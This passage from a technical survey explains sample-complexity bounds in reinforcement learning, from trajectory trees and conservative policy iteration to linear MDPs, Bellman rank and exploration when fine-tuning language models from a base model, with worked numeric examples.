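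This is the S·A lower bound again, since the tree has about as many states as there are sequences of actions. Sparse sampling helps when chance leads to a huge number of states but the learner has few decisions to make. Text is the opposite case. Adding a given token to a text always has the same result, so C = 1 is enough, but the tree of all 100-token texts still has 10⁴⁷⁰ leaves.

### One tree for many policies

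A learner can also settle for the best policy in some limited class. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng ask how much simulated data this takes.

As the section on Valiant explained, comparing 1,024 policies by testing each one separately takes 2,124 episodes per policy. A trajectory tree can be used to test them all together. It begins in a fixed starting state and contains one sampled outcome of every action there, one of every action in each resulting state, and so on for H steps. Any deterministic policy follows one path through the tree, and the rewards along that path are as good a sample of the policy's value as a fresh episode. So 2,124 trees are enough for all 1,024 policies.

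With two actions and H = 10, building one tree takes 2,046 simulator calls. The 2,124 trees take 4.3 million calls in total, while running separate episodes for each policy takes about 22 million steps. For a million policies, the trees take 7.2 million calls and the separate episodes take 37 billion steps.

The class can even be infinite. The bound then depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of choices between two actions. For policies that compare a weighted sum of their observations with a threshold, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters. Ten thousand trees of depth 10 have about 10 million places where a policy must choose. There are 2 to the power of 10 million ways to make these choices, but a class with a VC dimension of 10 can produce only about 10⁶⁴ of them. The bound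 depends on the natural logarithm of this number, which is about 150.

The policies don't need access to the whole state. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a lift controller. Its designers' simulator may track every waiting passenger, but the controller detects only which buttons people have pressed.

A similar bound holds without a simulator, for a learner that always starts in the same state and acts at random. A random ten-step episode agrees with a given policy about once in 1,024 times, which explains the exponential factor in this case. With H = 100, a single trajectory tree would take about 10³⁰ simulator calls. The guarantee is also relative to the policy class, so if every policy in the class is bad, the chosen policy will be bad too.

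### Choosing where to start

Kakade wanted bounds that don't depend on S and grow only polynomially with H. The factor exponential in H comes from having to find out which states matter. His algorithms instead receive a distribution μ over states, and the learner can restart at any time from a state drawn from μ.

The hillside example from the first section shows why starting states matter. If the learner currently rests everywhere, the advantage of climbing is the value of climbing once and then resting forever, minus the value of resting from the start.

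| State | Always rest | Climb once, then rest | Advantage of climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.200 | 0.162 | −0.038 |
| Middle | 0.180 | 0.612 | 0.432 |
| Top | 1.000 | 0.180 | −0.820 |

A learner that starts at the bottom and rests sees only the first row, so it finds nothing to improve. If it sometimes starts in the middle, it discovers that climbing from there is much better than resting. Climbing from the bottom is then worth 0.9 × 0.612 = 0.551, and the learner changes its policy there too.

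Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in general the scaled value of a new policy exceeds that of the current one by H times the average advantage of the new policy's actions, averaged over the states the new policy visits. For the best policy on the hillside, the average advantage is 0.052, which gives the full gain of 0.519. A learner that collects data with its current policy averages over the states that the current policy visits, which are the wrong ones for this formula.

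The same mismatch affects policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to increase the reward. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states in which two actions lead backwards and one leads forwards. A policy that acts at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the reward at the end. Until then, the learner estimates the gradient as zero, which is very close to the true gradient but gives no information about its direction.

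### Policy search from the last step backwards

Kakade's policy search algorithm starts with the last of the H steps. It draws many states from μ, takes a random action in each and records the rewards. From a given class of rules, it then picks the one whose actions did best on average. It works backward through the earlier steps in the same way, except that after each random action it follows the rules already chosen for the later steps. After H rounds it has one rule for every step. Each round resembles supervised learning, with states as the examples, actions as the labels, and some mistakes worse than others.

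Policy search needs on the order of A²H⁴/ε² steps, times the logarithm of the number of rules. For A = 2, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 4 million steps without the logarithm, while trajectory trees need only about 100,000. For H = 100, policy search needs 40 billion steps, again without the logarithm, and the trees need about 10³².

In return, Kakade gives up a guarantee against every policy in the class. The learner is guaranteed to match a given policy only to within ε plus a penalty of H times the total difference between μ and the distribution of states that the policy visits. For H = 10, a total difference of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.1, and a total difference of 0.1 gives a penalty of 1, which makes the guarantee empty. Kakade concedes that the bound looks weak, but points out that a classifier has essentially the same problem when it is trained on one population and tested on another.

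### Conservative policy iteration

The policy search algorithm may use a different rule at each step. Finding one good rule for all steps is harder, because the learner then repeats a mistake every time it returns to the same state. A new rule that is better in most states can therefore lower the overall value.

Kakade and Langford's solution is to change the policy only a little at a time. Their conservative policy iteration repeats three steps.

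1. A separate learning method proposes a new rule that has a large average advantage over the states the current policy visits when it starts from μ.
2. The algorithm estimates that average advantage from fresh restarts, and stops if it is below 2ε/3.
3. Otherwise it mixes the two, so that on each step the learner follows the new rule with a small probability α and the old policy the rest of the time.

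If α·H is small, the learner rarely departs from the old policy within the horizon, so it still visits roughly the states in which the algorithm measured the advantage. For an average advantage of 0.1 and H = 10, the right α is 0.0025, or one step in 400, which raises the value by at least 0.00125. Every update raises the value by at least ε²/72 and the value can't exceed 1, so the algorithm stops after at most 72/ε² updates (7,200 for ε = 0.1), regardless of S, H and μ.

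But the final policy can fall short of the best one by as much as 2ε·H² times a mismatch factor, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often μ produces it. With H = 10 and a mismatch factor of 10, getting within 0.1 of the best policy requires an ε of 0.00005, which raises the limit on updates to 29 billion. If μ is spread evenly over all the states, the factor can be as large as S, so the shortfall can again grow with the number of states unless someone knows roughly which states a good policy visits. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an annotated list of results, describes this requirement as "an oracle to the optimal state distribution".

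Making many small updates also takes many samples, because methods of this kind must collect new data with each new policy and can't reuse the old data (Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal, 2021). Researchers still want the stability of small steps. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that learned value functions tend to overestimate, which misleads greedy updates. It proposes a method whose value estimates are meant to stay below the true values, and this method matched or beat the standard ones in classical control tasks.

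### Environments with structure

Other approaches still aim to find the best policy overall but assume that what the learner finds out in one state also applies to others.

Kearns and Koller's version of E3 for factored MDPs assumes that the next value of each state variable depends only on the action and a few of the current variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables make about a billion states. If the next value of each depends on three current variables and on which of two actions the learner takes, 30 × 8 × 2 = 480 probabilities describe every transition. The learner can gather data about a combination of three values in any of the millions of states that share it. But it has to know in advance which variables depend on which, and it needs some way to plan in an MDP with a billion states.

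The version by Kakade, Kearns and Langford uses distances between states. It assumes that a learner can predict what an action does throughout a neighbourhood after trying it in several nearby states. The learner then has to explore every neighbourhood rather than every state. A robot in a hall of 10 by 10 metres might have 100 neighbourhoods of one square metre to explore. If its state had 20 such dimensions instead of two, it would have 10²⁰.

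In a linear MDP, the learner knows d features of every state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features. Steier gives a bound of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, or d³H²/ε² with scaled values. For d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the scaled bound is 10 million episodes, however many states there are. An ordinary MDP is a linear MDP with one feature for each state-action pair. The small example therefore has d = 20, and the scaled bound is 80 million episodes, compared with 20,000 for the best bound for ordinary MDPs. Steier warns that the bound doesn't apply to arbitrary features from a neural network. He suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether their errors on new data grow with the horizon.

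Low Bellman rank is a more general condition. Suppose the learner has a list of candidate value functions, one of which is correct. A wrong candidate violates the Bellman equation in some states, and its average violation depends on which policy brings the learner there. These averages form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate. The Bellman rank is the rank of this table, which is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be computed as weighted sums. If the rank is 10, a candidate whose average violation is zero under ten suitable policies has an average violation of zero under every policy.

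A robot that navigates ten rooms by camera may see millions of different images. If the room determines which images are likely and where each action leads, the rank is at most ten, because a policy affects the averages only through how often it takes the robot to each room. The learner then has to explore the rooms rather than every image.

### What a pretrained model adds

A language model starts reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge from learning to predict text. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much this base model helps with exploration.

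In this setting, the learner receives prompts, produces responses and can request a score for each response, for example from a person or a program that checks proofs. Adding a token always has the same result, so the transitions are known and only the scores are uncertain. The learner tries to maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. A parameter β sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller β permits larger changes.

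Foster and colleagues assume that the learner has a good representation. Each response has d features, and the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response by an exponential function of a weighted sum of its features, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The learner only has to find the d weights. This is a simplification, because it describes a model in which training changes only the last layer.

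They count the scores the learner requests separately from the responses it draws from the model, and use the number of responses to measure computation. The main quantity is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability to the base model's. If the best policy gives a certain proof half the time and the base model gives it once in a million tries, the coefficient is at least 500,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses the learner would have to draw to get a good one by chance.

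Good features are enough to keep the number of scores low. The XPO algorithm, which rewards the model for exploring, needs about d²/ε² scores even if coverage is poor, or 10,000 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. But Foster and colleagues know of no efficient way to do the optimization it requires. Online DPO, a common method that trains on the current model's responses without an exploration bonus, can need about as many scores as the coverage coefficient.

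The negative result is that good features alone don't keep the computation low. The proof uses a case with one good response, which the learner doesn't know and the base model rarely produces. The learner may draw responses from the base model or from any reweighted version of it, but it will hardly ever see the good response unless the weights it uses are already nearly right. It can either guess weights, which takes a number of tries exponential in d, or keep drawing from the base model until the good response appears.

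When scores lie between 0 and 1 and there are at least 1/β³ features, any algorithm must therefore either request scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of responses on the order of the coverage coefficient or e^(1/(2β)), whichever is smaller. The exponential is about 22,000 for β = 0.05 and about 70 billion for β = 0.02.

The SpannerSampling algorithm needs few scores and keeps the computation polynomial if coverage is good. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but requests scores only for pairs whose features differ in a way that the earlier pairs don't cover. The number of such pairs is limited however many the learner draws, like the number of new kinds of marble in Valiant's urn. The algorithm then estimates the weights and favours responses with high predicted scores.

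SpannerSampling ignores its predictions for responses unlike any it has scored, whereas R-max would be optimistic about those responses. Ignoring the predictions is safe only because, with good coverage, the best policy rarely gives such responses.

For d = 10, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is 40,000 scores and 640 billion draws times the coverage coefficient. These numbers are far too large to be practical, but they don't depend on the number of possible responses. Foster and colleagues also prove that changing only the training objective, as XPO does, can't achieve this. An algorithm that explores only with reweighted versions of the base model can't both use few scores and run in polynomial time.

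The coverage coefficient has the same form as Kakade and Langford's mismatch factor, with the base model in place of μ. In both cases, the learner doesn't have to visit every state because prior knowledge leads it to the states that a good policy visits. In conservative policy iteration, a person has to supply that knowledge, while a language model gets it from its training text. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which existing models had favourable coverage on tasks of interest.

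Coverage of whole responses is still a strong assumption. If the base model gives each correct token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, it writes the complete response about once in 10³⁰ tries, although each token on its own takes only two tries on average. A model can return to a partial text and continue from there, like the learner in the combination lock that keeps notes. Foster and colleagues show that, with this kind of exploration, the amount of computation depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. Their result also assumes that a model of the same kind can represent the best policy one token at a time.
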